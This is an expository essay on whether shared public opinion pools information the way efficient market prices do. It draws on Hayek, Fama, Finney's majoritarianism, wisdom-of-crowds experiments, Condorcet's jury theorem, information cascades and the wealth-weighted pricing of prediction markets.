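# Whether collective belief works like an efficient market

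## Efficient prices and the claim that shared belief works like them

In an efficient market, prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can expect to profit by using that information to trade against them. Economists developed the idea for stock exchanges, where it explains why people who study shares for a living rarely do better than people who buy a little of everything. Prices result from the trades of many people who each know something different, and some writers have noticed that public opinion forms in a similar way. Millions of people form views on whether a drug works or a war will end soon, and they draw on different evidence. If common opinion pools their knowledge as a price does, someone who disagrees with it has about as much reason for self-doubt as an amateur investor who thinks a share is mispriced.

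Collective belief here means the average or most common opinion of a population on a question of fact. The comparison with markets is related to older ideas, such as the view that true opinions win out in open competition, which is usually traced to John Stuart Mill and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes. The newer version adds a theory from economics that defines fairly precisely what it means for a price to reflect information, and what would count as evidence that it does not.

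### Dispersed knowledge and the price of tin

In the 1940s economists were still arguing over whether a central authority could run an economy as well as competing firms do. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that the advocates of planning had misdescribed the problem. Finding the best use of a country's resources would be a matter of calculation if one mind held all the relevant facts, but those facts are scattered among separate people in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict each other.

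Hayek mostly had in mind everyday knowledge, such as one person's knowledge that a machine stands idle half the week, or that of a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. A planning board cannot collect this knowledge as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in place and quality, and those differences may determine what someone should do. Hayek allowed that well-chosen experts might be in the best position when the knowledge is scientific, but he added that someone would still have to choose the experts.

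Leaving decisions to the person on the spot solves only half of the problem, since that person also needs to know about conditions elsewhere. Prices convey the necessary information. Suppose that someone finds a new use for tin, or that a source of tin fails. A few people learn of it directly and change what they buy, which raises the price of tin. Manufacturers who have heard nothing about the cause start to use less tin, demand shifts to its substitutes, then to the substitutes for those, and the adjustment spreads through the whole economy. Hayek thought it significant that the users of tin need not know which event occurred. He compared the price system to a telecommunications network that lets producers watch a few pointers, much as an engineer watches dials.

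A price of this kind conveys a conclusion without the reasons for it. The manufacturer learns how much to economise without learning anything about mines. Someone who adopts a consensus they have not examined is in a similar position, which is a large part of the analogy's appeal. But Hayek claimed less for prices than later theorists did. He said that people "move in the right direction" and that their adjustments are probably never perfect. The price of tin also cannot turn out true or false, so a comparison with belief needs a different kind of price and a stricter standard for judging it.

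### What makes a price efficient

Prediction markets supply the right kind of price. Their contracts pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing if it does not. The best-known operators are Kalshi and Polymarket. CNBC, CNN and Dow Jones have agreed to carry prediction-market data in their coverage, according to the University of Michigan's *Prediction Markets as "Truth Machines"* (2026).

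Take a contract that pays $1 if a certain bill becomes law this year. It trades at 60 cents, and the available evidence puts the true chance at 70%. A buyer makes 40 cents if the bill passes and loses 60 cents if it fails, so the average gain is

0.70 × $0.40 − 0.30 × $0.60 = $0.28 − $0.18 = $0.10.

Any single purchase may lose money, but over many purchases like it, the buyer gains 10 cents each on average. Other people can work this out too, and their buying pushes the price up until, at 70 cents, the average gain is zero and there is no more reason to buy. The finance professor Mitchell Petersen describes the same process for shares in Kellogg Insight's *The Groucho Marx Theory of Efficient Markets* (2019). Investors buy underpriced shares and sell overpriced ones, and their trades move prices toward value although the investors care only about the money. Petersen also points out that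 the theory derives the equality of price and value from assumptions about what traders do, rather than assuming it, so anyone who doubts the result can examine those assumptions.

The price of 70 cents can still move, and a trader may even know which way it will probably go. Suppose a committee votes on the bill tomorrow. There is an 80% chance that the vote goes well and the contract rises to 80 cents, and a 20% chance that it goes badly and the contract falls to 30. The average of tomorrow's prices is 0.80 × 80 + 0.20 × 30 = 70 cents, the same as today's price. Someone who buys today has an 80% chance of gaining 10 cents and a 20% chance of losing 40, which average out to zero, so knowing that the price will probably rise gives a trader no expected profit.

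The defining property of an efficient price is that nobody can predict its average future change from the stated information, after allowing for risk and the normal return. If today's price equals the probability of the event given everything known today, it must also equal the average of the probabilities people might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its chance. If the price were expected to rise, traders would have left some of today's evidence out of it. In symbols, with p for the price and Φ for the information, E(p at t+1 | Φ at t) = p at t. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

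Eugene Fama gave the standard statement of the theory in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), and later won a Nobel prize largely for this work. He called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, but admitted that the phrase was too general to test. To make it testable, he compared each price with the price expected from earlier information. In an efficient market the difference averages zero, whatever part of that information a trader uses to decide when to buy. Fama called this a fair game. The French mathematician Louis Bachelier had already proposed in 1900 that a speculator's expected profit should be zero.

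The fair game is looser than the equation above because it lets prices rise on average. Investors who dislike risk will hold a risky asset only if they expect some gain, as Econlib's encyclopedia entry on the theory explains. The price of the $1 contract can also rise on average, because of interest. If the contract pays out in a year and a bank would pay 5% interest meanwhile, a buyer who thinks the chance is 70% will offer only about 67 cents, and the expected gain of about 3 cents is the normal return on the money. A price therefore can't always be read directly as a probability. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies contracts on whether a company's earnings will beat the analysts' consensus. It first derives the conditions under which the price represents what traders believe the probability to be.

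The allowance for a normal return also complicates every test of the theory. When a trading rule seems to beat the market, the price may have been inefficient, or the economist may have underestimated the return that investors demand for the risk. Fama accepted this problem as unavoidable, because the theory cannot be tested without some assumption about normal returns.

### Efficient relative to whose information

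If an aide to the committee chair knows on the evening before the vote that it will go well, the aide can predict that the contract, now at 70 cents, will trade at 80 the next day, a gain of 10 cents. Everyone else can predict no gain. The same price is therefore efficient relative to everyone else's information but not relative to the aide's, so a claim that a price is efficient must specify the information. The "true chance" of 70% is also relative to a certain body of evidence, and the aide would put it higher.

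Fama sorted the tests of efficiency by the information they use. In the weak form, prices reflect past prices, so a rule such as "buy whatever rose yesterday" earns no more than the normal return. In the semi-strong form, prices also reflect all obviously public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits, so an investor who reads the annual report is too late to profit from it. In the strong form, prices reflect even what only insiders know, so insiders could not profit from that knowledge either.

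Fama never expected efficiency in its full sense to be literally true, and called it an "extreme null hypothesis". In 1970 he saw no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms, and limited evidence against the strong form. John Cochrane, a finance economist, gives a friendly account of the later record in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*. Professional fund managers do not systematically outperform well-diversified passive investments, which fits the theory. Share prices usually react strongly when inside information comes out, which they would not do if they already reflected it, so the strong form fails roughly where one would expect it to.

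An efficient market can crash, so long as nobody could have predicted the crash from the available information. Cochrane also complains that critics tend to overlook this after a crash and treat the failure to predict it as proof that the market was inefficient. Efficiency rules out only predictable errors, which matters for the comparison with belief. For example, 50 cents is an efficient price for a contract that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, but it doesn't help anyone predict the toss.

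Efficiency also doesn't require traders to agree. Fama listed three conditions that would guarantee it: trading costs nothing, everyone has all the information for free, and everyone agrees on its implications. No real market meets these conditions, but Fama argued that they aren't necessary, and that a market may be efficient if "sufficient numbers" of investors have ready access to the information. Disagreement among traders doesn't make a market inefficient unless some of them consistently make better evaluations of the evidence than those reflected in the price. Likewise, disagreement among the public would not by itself be a reason to distrust its average belief.

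### The average opinion of humanity as a default

In *Philosophical Majoritarianism* (2007), the software developer Hal Finney proposed that people should treat collective belief with something like the respect given to efficient prices. The essay appeared on 20 March that year on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgment run by the economist Robin Hanson. Majoritarianism usually means that the majority should rule; Finney added "philosophical" to make it a doctrine about what to believe. He held that, on most issues, the average opinion of humanity is a better and less biased guide to the truth than one's own judgment.

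Finney's main proposal is that people should start with the majority's opinion and leave it only for strong reasons. Most people instead start with their own opinion and ask whether the majority has good reasons to differ. Under Finney's proposal, the fact that one's own view seems sound is not a strong enough reason to leave the majority. He meant this to counter overconfidence. People tend to think their opinions are better justified than they are, so a biased person would also feel like a well-founded exception. He also offered a statistical argument that if opinions form a bell curve around a slightly mistaken average, people on the whole would improve their estimates by moving to the middle.

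Finney granted that majorities have been verifiably wrong, but he was defending deference to them only as a default that works on most questions. A cleverer objection is that the doctrine refutes itself, since most people reject it. Finney answered that most people already defer to others on many matters, including facts on which their survival depends. He also suggested that this might be a rare case where he could justifiably overrule the majority, because overconfidence is unlikely to lead anyone to a doctrine that tells them to give up their own judgment. The second answer is ingenious, but it relies on Finney's own assessment of which biases affected him.

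The essay does not mention markets, but its readers quickly made the connection. Elanor (2007) linked the doctrine to Hayek's paper and to James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* in *Believing in the Majority*, a blog post from the same day, but suspected that Finney meant it largely as a thought experiment. A reader then compared majoritarianism with the efficient-market hypothesis almost point by point in a comment under *Tsuyoku Naritai! (I Want To Become Stronger)*, an essay on self-improvement that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had published on 27 March 2007.

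| Efficient markets | Majoritarian belief |
|---|---|
| A widely traded share can have the wrong price, but on average accepting the price is the best bet. | The majority can be very wrong, but on average accepting its view is the best bet. |
| A share that loses half its value in a year does not refute the theory. | A case in which the majority was wrong does not refute the doctrine. |
| People with inside information can earn more than the normal return. | People may dissent when they know something the majority does not, such as the colour of a particular person's eyes. |
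| Fund managers depart from the market because that is their job. | Scientists and academics depart from accepted views because that is theirs. |
| Some people pick shares for entertainment. | Some people may hold unusual views because they enjoy them, perhaps religious views among them. |
| If everyone relied on the price, nobody would keep it efficient. | If everyone relied on the majority, nobody would supply the independent judgments behind it. |

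By the second row, anecdotes can't refute either doctrine, which is fair for the reason Cochrane gives about crashes. To give a real counterexample, one would have to name, in advance, a kind of question on which majorities err and the direction of their error, which would be the equivalent of a predictable drift in a market.

A later post on Overcoming Bias, *Beware of Information Porn*, thanked a commenter, ChrisA, for pointing out the parallel and took it further. The title plays on a warning against "investment porn" by Dimensional Fund Advisors, an investment firm with Fama among its directors. The firm meant exciting articles about the next great share, which give readers a sense of inside knowledge although everything in them is public. According to the post, arguments and data in favour of controversial opinions work in the same way. Because the evidence is public, the consensus already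 reflects it, and a reader who thinks it confers an advantage is deluded. This claim is much stronger than Finney's default and amounts to applying the semi-strong form of Fama's hypothesis to opinion, so that only private knowledge can justify dissent.

One reader replied that such reasoning plainly fails for scientific truth, and that seeing the parallel between shared belief and market prices had only made efficient markets harder to believe in.

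### The argument in five premises

Together, these pieces make an argument that applies to both share prices and common opinions. The fifth premise is also the conclusion, so the other four have to support it.

1. Different people hold different pieces of the information that bears on a question.
2. Some public figure or consensus combines these pieces.
3. People who know better than the public figure gain by correcting it.
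4. Their corrections remove its predictable errors.
5. So an individual should not expect to do better than the public figure.

Some of this is built into a liquid market, where people can quickly buy or sell at close to the posted price. Every trade leaves a price that anyone can look up. Traders can profit by correcting that price, because the contract pays $1 or nothing regardless of what the crowd thinks. Someone who buys at 60 cents when the chance of a payout is 70% gains 10 cents on average, and the purchase pushes the price in the right direction. Traders don't have to be public-spirited, persuasive, or even willing to explain themselves for this to work.

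A market does not guarantee the rest. Whether people hold different pieces of the relevant information depends on the question, since nobody may know anything useful, or everyone may rely on the same source. A price may also combine what traders know poorly. Corrections remove predictable error only if informed traders bring in enough money and costs do not keep them out, which is what Fama's "sufficient numbers" means in practice.

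For collective belief, nearly all of the premises still have to be shown. No exchange publishes humanity's average opinion. Pollsters measure it on some questions, and on others people guess it from the views of those around them. On some questions it is unclear what the average would be. An anonymous commenter on Elanor's post observed that no major religion commands a majority, so most people must be wrong about religion whichever view is right. Premise 3 needs even more support. A person isn't paid for holding a correct but unpopular opinion, and holding it moves the average of eight billion people by one part in eight billion. If better-informed people do correct a common opinion, they must do it by persuading others, and they need an incentive to make the effort. Premise 4 then requires that the people who persuade others be the ones who know better.

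In both settings, the conclusion applies only to people who have no relevant information beyond what the public figure reflects, which is why the comment in the table could make an exception for insiders. It also allows for degrees of deference, meaning how far someone adopts the common view in place of their own. Econlib's *How Confident Should You Be* considers an investor whose research gives a different fair price from the market's. Out of respect for the consensus, the investor allows some chance that the market is right and reduces the bet accordingly. Under the Kelly rule, a standard formula for sizing bets, an even chance that the market is right cuts the bet in half. Finney's default is close to full deference, and *Beware of Information Porn* is even more deferential, at least where the evidence is public.

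Finney reaches the conclusion without premises 3 and 4. He argues that the average deserves trust because people's biases point in different directions and largely cancel, not because anyone profits from correcting the majority. Hayek had rejected a similar explanation for the steadiness of economic totals. He attributed it to the deliberate adjustments people make every day, such as one supplier stepping in at once when another fails to deliver, rather than to the law of large numbers or random changes that offset each other. A defender of collective belief can appeal to either mechanism, but would need evidence about how people's errors relate to one another to support cancellation, and evidence about what people stand to gain to support correction.

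## Averaging many judgments: why it helps and when it fails

Finney's argument depends on people's errors canceling out. If one person guesses too high and another too low, their average may be closer to the truth than either guess. This does happen, and the mathematics is simple, but it implies less than talk of the "wisdom of crowds" suggests.

### Finney's bell curve

In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, Finney pictured opinions on some question as a bell curve, with the truth a little to one side of the peak. He shaded the part of the curve for people whose views are closer to the truth than the average is. The shaded area is always less than half the total, so most people would do better to adopt the average. It shrinks as the average gets closer to the truth and as opinions spread more widely.

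One formula covers all of these observations. Let b be the distance between the average and the truth, in standard deviations (about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its centre). To beat the average, a person must be on the same side of it as the truth and less than 2b away from it, because anyone further out overshoots the truth by more than the average misses it. The share of people in that range is

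Φ(2b) − 1/2,

where Φ(x) no longer means a body of information but the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. If the average is off by a quarter of a standard deviation, 19% of people beat it. If it is off by a whole standard deviation, 48% do. The share never reaches half, since half the population is on the wrong side of the average, but at 48% a person who defers is only slightly more likely to gain than to lose.

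Guessing games give some support to Finney's picture. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked groups of 40 people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the number of candies in a jar. On average, 35% of the participants made an independent guess closer to the truth than their group's mean. Accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another, with average correlations of 0.03 to 0.04. Someone who beat the average once therefore had little reason to expect to do it again, at least on questions where nobody was an expert.

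The argument works whenever as many people are above the average as below it, even without a bell curve, but opinion is often more lopsided. One reader of Overcoming Bias asked what the graph of opinions on the age of the Earth would look like in a town where half the people are evangelical Christians. Suppose 60% of the town says 4.5 billion years, which is about right, and 40% says 6,000 years. The mean is 2.7 billion years, which nobody in town believes, and 60% of the town is closer to the truth than the mean is.

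A single wild guess can also make the average worse than most of the individual guesses. If the truth is 10, and nine people guess 10 while one guesses 110, the mean is 20, and the nine who were right would make their estimates worse by adopting it.

Guesses about large quantities are often skewed, with most of them low and a few enormously high. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked students in Zurich for facts about Switzerland, such as its population density, which was 184 people per square kilometre. The mean of the first guesses was 2,644. The median, or middle guess, was 130. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so limits the pull of the huge ones, was 132. Across all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3% of cases, because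 the guesses were skewed. When the guesses were compared on a logarithmic scale, the average was closer in 77.1% of cases.

Using logarithms made sense because many students were unsure even of the right order of magnitude. Still, how accurate the crowd looks depends on which average is applied to the same guesses, and even the better averages were far off on some questions. For example, the police had recorded 9,272 assaults in 2006, but the median guess was 4,000.

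### Why the mean beats its average member

One result about averages holds for any set of guesses, lopsided or not:

average individual squared error = crowd's squared error + variance of opinion.

The crowd's error is the error of the mean guess, and the variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from that mean. Suppose the guesses are 40, 50 and 90 and the truth is 50. The mean is 60, so the crowd's squared error is 10² = 100. The individual squared errors are 100, 0 and 1,600, which average about 567. The guesses lie 20, 10 and 30 away from the mean, so the variance is (400 + 100 + 900)/3, or about 467. Adding the crowd's squared error of 100 to the variance gives about 567, the average individual squared error.

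To see why this always works, we can split each person's error into the distance from the guess to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth. Squaring their sum gives the square of each distance plus a cross term. The cross terms add up to zero across the group because the distances above the mean exactly offset the distances below it.

Variance can't be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. The mean can still do worse than most of its members. In the example with nine guesses of 10 and one of 110, the crowd's squared error is 100 and the members' average is 1,000, but that average is higher only because of the one terrible guess, and the other nine members all beat the mean.

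The identity also doesn't guarantee that the mean is close to the truth. Suppose the guesses are still 40, 50 and 90, but the truth is 500. The crowd's squared error is now 193,600, and the average individual's is about 194,067. The difference is still about 467, because it depends only on how much people disagree with one another. The crowd is wrong by 440, and someone who defers to it gains almost nothing.

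For the same reason, disagreement alone doesn't make the group's average more accurate. Recruiting people with more extreme opinions increases the variance, but it increases the average individual error by just as much unless the newcomers move the mean toward the truth.

### Majority votes

Many questions have a yes or no answer, and there the counterpart of the mean is a majority vote. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century how reliable such a vote can be. His jury theorem assumes that there are two options, that people vote for the one they believe to be correct, that each person has the same chance r of being right, and that one person's vote has no bearing on whether another's is right. With n voters and n odd, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of

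C(n, h) × r^h × (1 − r)^(n − h)

over every number h of correct votes greater than n/2, where C(n, h) counts the ways to choose h voters out of n. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. For 101 such voters the figure is about 98%.

If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule* (Bradley and Thompson, 2011) calculates how much even a tiny edge or handicap in voters' accuracy affects the majority's accuracy.

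| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 48% |
| 105 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,005 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,005 | 98% | 2% |

Asking more people therefore helps only if they are better than chance on the question at hand, and competence on simple questions doesn't guarantee competence on complicated ones. Bradley and Thompson considered a theory made of five unrelated claims, all of them true. Someone with a 51% chance of accepting each claim accepts all five only about 3.5% of the time. If 10,005 such people vote on the whole theory, they almost certainly reject it. If they vote on the claims one by one, they accept all five 89% of the time. Public opinion about a long chain of reasoning could be far worse than public opinion about each step.

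### Errors that people share

Independence does most of the work in Condorcet's theorem, and people rarely have it. When their errors are correlated, adding more people soon stops helping. If every pair of people has an error correlation of ρ, then n people are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, in the sense that their average varies as much as the average of that many independent guesses would. With a correlation of 0.1, which seems modest, 1,000 people count as about 10. A million people also count as about 10, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

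People's errors can be correlated even if they never talk to each other. Becker's dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), recounts an argument by the social scientist Scott Page that people who have never met will make the same mistakes if they all use the same way of predicting. Averaging the forecasts of a thousand economists with the same model is therefore not much better than using the forecast of one.

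A bias that everyone shares is worse still, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all. Suppose a photograph makes a building look 20 metres taller than it is, and people's guesses also vary at random by about 30 metres. Averaging 1,000 independent guesses removes nearly all of the random error but leaves the estimate about 20 metres too high. Finney's assumption that biases largely cancel is plausible for guesses about candies in a jar, but when a whole population has learned the same error, as voters may have about economics, the average will contain it too.

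The philosopher John Rawls thought that jury theorems could not apply to democracies, because citizens constantly influence one another. Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, replies that people can listen to the same debate and still vote independently, each on their own best judgment. He offers versions of the theorem in which the majority's reliability rises gradually with the degree of independence, and he considers factions and slavish obedience to opinion leaders much more harmful than discussion. Some arithmetic supports him. If 105 voters who are each right 60% of the time form five equal blocs, and each bloc copies its leader, the majority is right only when at least three of the five leaders are, which happens 68% of the time. If everyone votes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

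Debate can also do harm by exposing everyone to the same misleading evidence. Even if the listeners then vote independently, each one's chance of being right about that question may have fallen below half.

### How a crowd can follow two people

Copying can spread even when everyone is honest and reasons correctly. Two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described how this happens. In an information cascade, people decide one after another and can see earlier people's conclusions but not their evidence.

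Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has a private piece of evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. The claim is false, but the first two people have evidence that points the wrong way.

1. The first person's evidence points to "true", so this person says "true".
2. The second person's evidence also points to "true", and this person agrees. If it had pointed to "false", it would have balanced the first person's evidence, and the second person (by assumption) would have gone with their own. Everyone can therefore work out what evidence both of them had.
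3. The third person's evidence points to "false", but two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Each piece shifts the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds in favour of the claim are 1.5 × 1.5 / 1.5 = 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The third person sensibly says "true".
4. The fourth person realises that the third would have said "true" whatever their evidence was, and so learns nothing from the answer. The fourth person is now in exactly the same position as the third, and so is everyone who follows.

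After a thousand people have spoken, they all share the same false opinion. An observer might take their agreement for overwhelming evidence, but it reflects only what the first two people knew, which would justify 69% confidence in that opinion.

The first two people are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. Otherwise their evidence cancels and the process starts again with the next pair. A cascade therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%. If 101 people with the same evidence voted at once, the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time. In Banerjee's version, as Becker describes it, one mistaken person can mislead everyone else just by going first.

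The trouble comes from sharing verdicts without the evidence behind them. If the third person had said "true, although my own evidence points the other way", the fourth could have used that evidence. Opinion polls and casual remarks about what everyone thinks usually leave out this kind of evidence.

### What happens when people see each other's guesses

Cascades are a worst case because people speak only once, in order, and can only say yes or no. In two well-known experiments, people could revise their numerical guesses after seeing other people's, and the results seem to contradict each other.

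Lorenz and colleagues ran 12 sessions of 12 students, who sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times in a row, and earned more for answers closer to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the average of the group's previous guesses on some questions, everyone's guesses on others, and nothing on the rest. Seeing other guesses made opinions converge without significantly reducing the group's collective error, measured on a logarithmic scale. The truth also ended up farther from the middle of the range of guesses and closer to its edge, while the students became more confident. The researchers concluded that even mild social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds.

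Becker and colleagues recruited 1,360 people online and let them revise their guesses twice. In 13 groups of 40, each person saw the average guess of four neighbours, so everyone had the same number of connections. In another 13 groups, one randomly chosen person was connected to everybody, and the others saw only that person's guess. People in eight control groups revised their answers alone. In the groups with equal connections, the spread of opinion fell by 43%, but the error of the mean also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and the mean became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups. In the groups with a central person, the error of the mean fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central guess pulled the group toward the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the group away.

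Much of the conflict disappears when we separate the accuracy of the group from the accuracy of its members. In the earlier example, the guesses were 40, 50 and 90, and the truth was 50. If everyone moves halfway to the mean of 60, the guesses become 50, 55 and 75. The mean is still 60, so the group is no more accurate, but the average individual squared error drops from 567 to 217. The truth, which used to be the middle guess, is now the lowest. If everyone had moved three-quarters of the way, it would have been outside the range. An outsider who assumes that the truth is somewhere in the middle of people's opinions is therefore worse off, even though those people have become more accurate on average.

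This is roughly what happened in Zurich. In *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011), the psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out that the students' own estimates had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues agreed in *Reply to Farrell* (2011), but added that the error identity makes such an improvement inevitable when opinions converge and the collective error stays the same. They worried about "collective tunnel vision", in which a group looks more reliable to outsiders than it is.

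Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, later put the same point in terms of changes. The change in average individual error equals the change in the crowd's error plus the change in variance, so when opinions converge, average individual error always falls more, or rises less, than the crowd's error. They reanalysed 2,236 trials from six papers, including both of these experiments, and found that opinions converged in 90% of the trials. People who revised their guesses were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, often even when the group's mean became less accurate.

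Researchers still disagree about whether the mean itself improves. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, it improved because people with worse guesses tended to revise them more. For example, if three people guess 40, 50 and 90 and the correct answer is 50, the mean is 60. If the person who guessed 50 stays put while the others move halfway to the mean, the guesses become 50, 50 and 75, and the mean falls to about 58. Becker, who ran a rival study, argues from simulations that the Zurich study was too small to detect such a gain. The Zurich team did report a slight decline in collective error, especially when students saw the group's average, but they attributed it to a quirk of their questions. Most guesses were too low and the displayed mean was far too high, so seeing it moved the guesses up toward the truth.

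The kind of question also matters. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When the first guesses formed roughly a bell curve, groups did better if influence was spread evenly. When a few guesses were enormous, groups did better if some members had more influence than others. A plain mean gives every wild guess its full share of the weight, but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to be the person who made one. If nine people guess 10 and one guesses 110, the mean is 20. Giving a random leader an extra third of the weight moves the estimate to about 17 nine times out of ten, and to 50 the other time. So leaders can make a group more accurate most of the time while making its worst mistakes much worse.

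These experiments are fairly encouraging for someone deciding whether to defer. Pilgrim and Becker found that even the most accurate participants were more likely to improve than not after hearing from others, although their data could not isolate true experts. This counts against an objection from one of Finney's readers that the average doesn't help people who are already in the shaded area. In theory, too, an expert should give the crowd some weight. If the expert's errors are typically about 10 and the crowd's about 20, and the two are independent and unbiased, the best estimate puts 80% of the weight on the expert and 20% on the crowd, and its typical error is about 9. Deference mainly harms people who consult the crowd afterwards, because they can no longer see how much its members originally disagreed.

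### Which average, and whose opinions

In the cases so far, the members of each crowd, and usually the method of averaging, were fixed in advance, but neither is fixed for humanity as a whole. Robin Hanson's *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, on Overcoming Bias, lists questions that Finney's doctrine would eventually have to answer, and some of them greatly affect what "the average opinion" is.

One question is which kind of average to use. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%. A geometric average, rescaled so that the chances of the event and its opposite add up to 100%, is about 9%. Another question is whom to count. Hanson asked about babies, the dead, people not yet born, and people who don't understand the question. A reader of Overcoming Bias imagined asking everyone in the world what the Russian word "piva" means. It is a form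 of the word for beer, and a Russian speaker's answer is more trustworthy than a worldwide majority's. Hanson also asked what to do when the average differs from the view of the relevant experts, or when the answer depends on how the question is worded.

He asks whether a majoritarian should adopt today's average opinion or a forecast of tomorrow's when opinion is moving steadily in one direction. This matters for the comparison with markets because an efficient price has no predictable drift beyond the normal return. When opinion drifts predictably toward a view because evidence for it is slowly becoming known, today's average leaves out information already available to an observer.

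Hanson still thought Finney's position might have more supporters than Finney expected. People who think they are better than average can still agree that an average person gains by adopting the average view, so they may think the advice is right for Finney but not for themselves.

Weighting people by competence would address several of these challenges. For yes-or-no votes under Condorcet's assumptions, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability r is proportional to the logarithm of r/(1 − r). Someone who is right 90% of the time should therefore get more than five times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. But it is hard to find out who is competent. Bradley and Thompson suggest letting people judge their own competence. Each voter gets ten votes for ten questions and can cast several on the questions they know best. This works well in their model if people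 can tell which subjects they are better at.

In their 1981 book *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*, the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner proposed relying instead on people's opinions of each other. The idea also appeared on Overcoming Bias as "Meta Majoritarianism". Each person divides a total weight of 1 among the members of the group, including themselves, according to how reliable they think each member is. Suppose three people assign these weights:

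| Who assigns the weight | Weight for Ann | Weight for Ben | Weight for Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cal | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Ann thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, Ben thinks 40% and Cal thinks 20%. If each of them adopts the average given by the weights in their own row of the table, their estimates become 60%, 52% and 48%. If they repeat the step with the same weights, they get about 56%, 54% and 54%, and they eventually settle on 55%. The plain average of their original estimates is about 47%. The final 55% is a weighted average of those original estimates, with a weight of one half on Ann's and one quarter on each of the others. Averaging the rows of the table, with each person's row counted by that person's final weight, gives the same final weights again.

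The method takes some account of expertise without anyone having to appoint the experts, but it depends on esteem going to the right people. It uses the same mathematics as the model Becker and colleagues used for social influence, in which the most influential members largely determine where the group ends up. If the members of a closed sect give weight only to each other, while everyone else gives the sect even 1% of their weight, repeated averaging eventually gives the sect all of the weight.

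Hanson had further reservations. Someone who is good at predicting rain may be bad at judging who else is good at it. Lehrer and Wagner allowed for this with separate weights at each level, but reliability also varies by topic and over time. More fundamentally, a weighted average of probabilities is often the wrong way to combine what people know. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and separate pieces of evidence bring each of them to 70%. Any average of their opinions is 70%, but their pooled information justifies about 84%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise them from even to about 5.4 to 1.

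Hanson kept the scheme's lesson that people who dissent should ask what makes them better than respected others think they are. Market prices also behave like weighted averages, but the weights depend on how much money people are willing to risk, not on what others think of them.

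## What a market price combines: beliefs, money and information

Two people who both think a 40-cent contract is worth 60 cents may bet very different amounts on it, one a tenth of their savings and the other all of them. Economists have worked out the price that each of several betting styles produces, and only some of these prices are an average of the traders' beliefs.

### Cautious bettors and the wealth-weighted mean

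*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) starts with traders who care about the logarithm of their wealth. To them, going from $1,000 to $2,000 is as good as going from $2,000 to $4,000, and losing everything is infinitely bad. They bet more when a price looks more wrong, but they never bet everything they have. The Kelly rule for sizing bets leads to the same stakes.

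Suppose a trader with wealth w thinks an event has probability q and buys x contracts at price p. The trader ends up with w + x(1 − p) if the event happens and w − xp if it doesn't, and so chooses x to maximise

q × ln(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) × ln(w − xp).

At the best x, buying slightly more brings no further gain, which means that

q(1 − p) / (w + x(1 − p)) = (1 − q)p / (w − xp).

Solving this for x gives

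x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

A negative x means that the trader sells. The size of the bet grows in proportion to the trader's wealth and to the gap between belief and price. Every contract that one person buys, someone else sells, so the values of x must add up to zero across the market. Since p(1 − p) is the same for everyone, it drops out of that sum, and what remains is

p = (sum of wq) / (sum of w).

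The price is therefore the mean belief, weighted by each person's wealth. The economist Steven Gjerstad independently reached the same result in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*.

Imagine a market of two people: a sceptic with $900 who puts the chance at 30%, and an enthusiast with $100 who puts it at 90%. The price is

(900 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.90) / 1,000 = 0.36,

or 36 cents. At that price the enthusiast wants to buy about 234 contracts, which cost $84 of her $100, and the sceptic wants to sell exactly that many. A poll of the two would give an average of 60%. If they swapped fortunes, the price would rise to 84 cents although neither had changed their mind.

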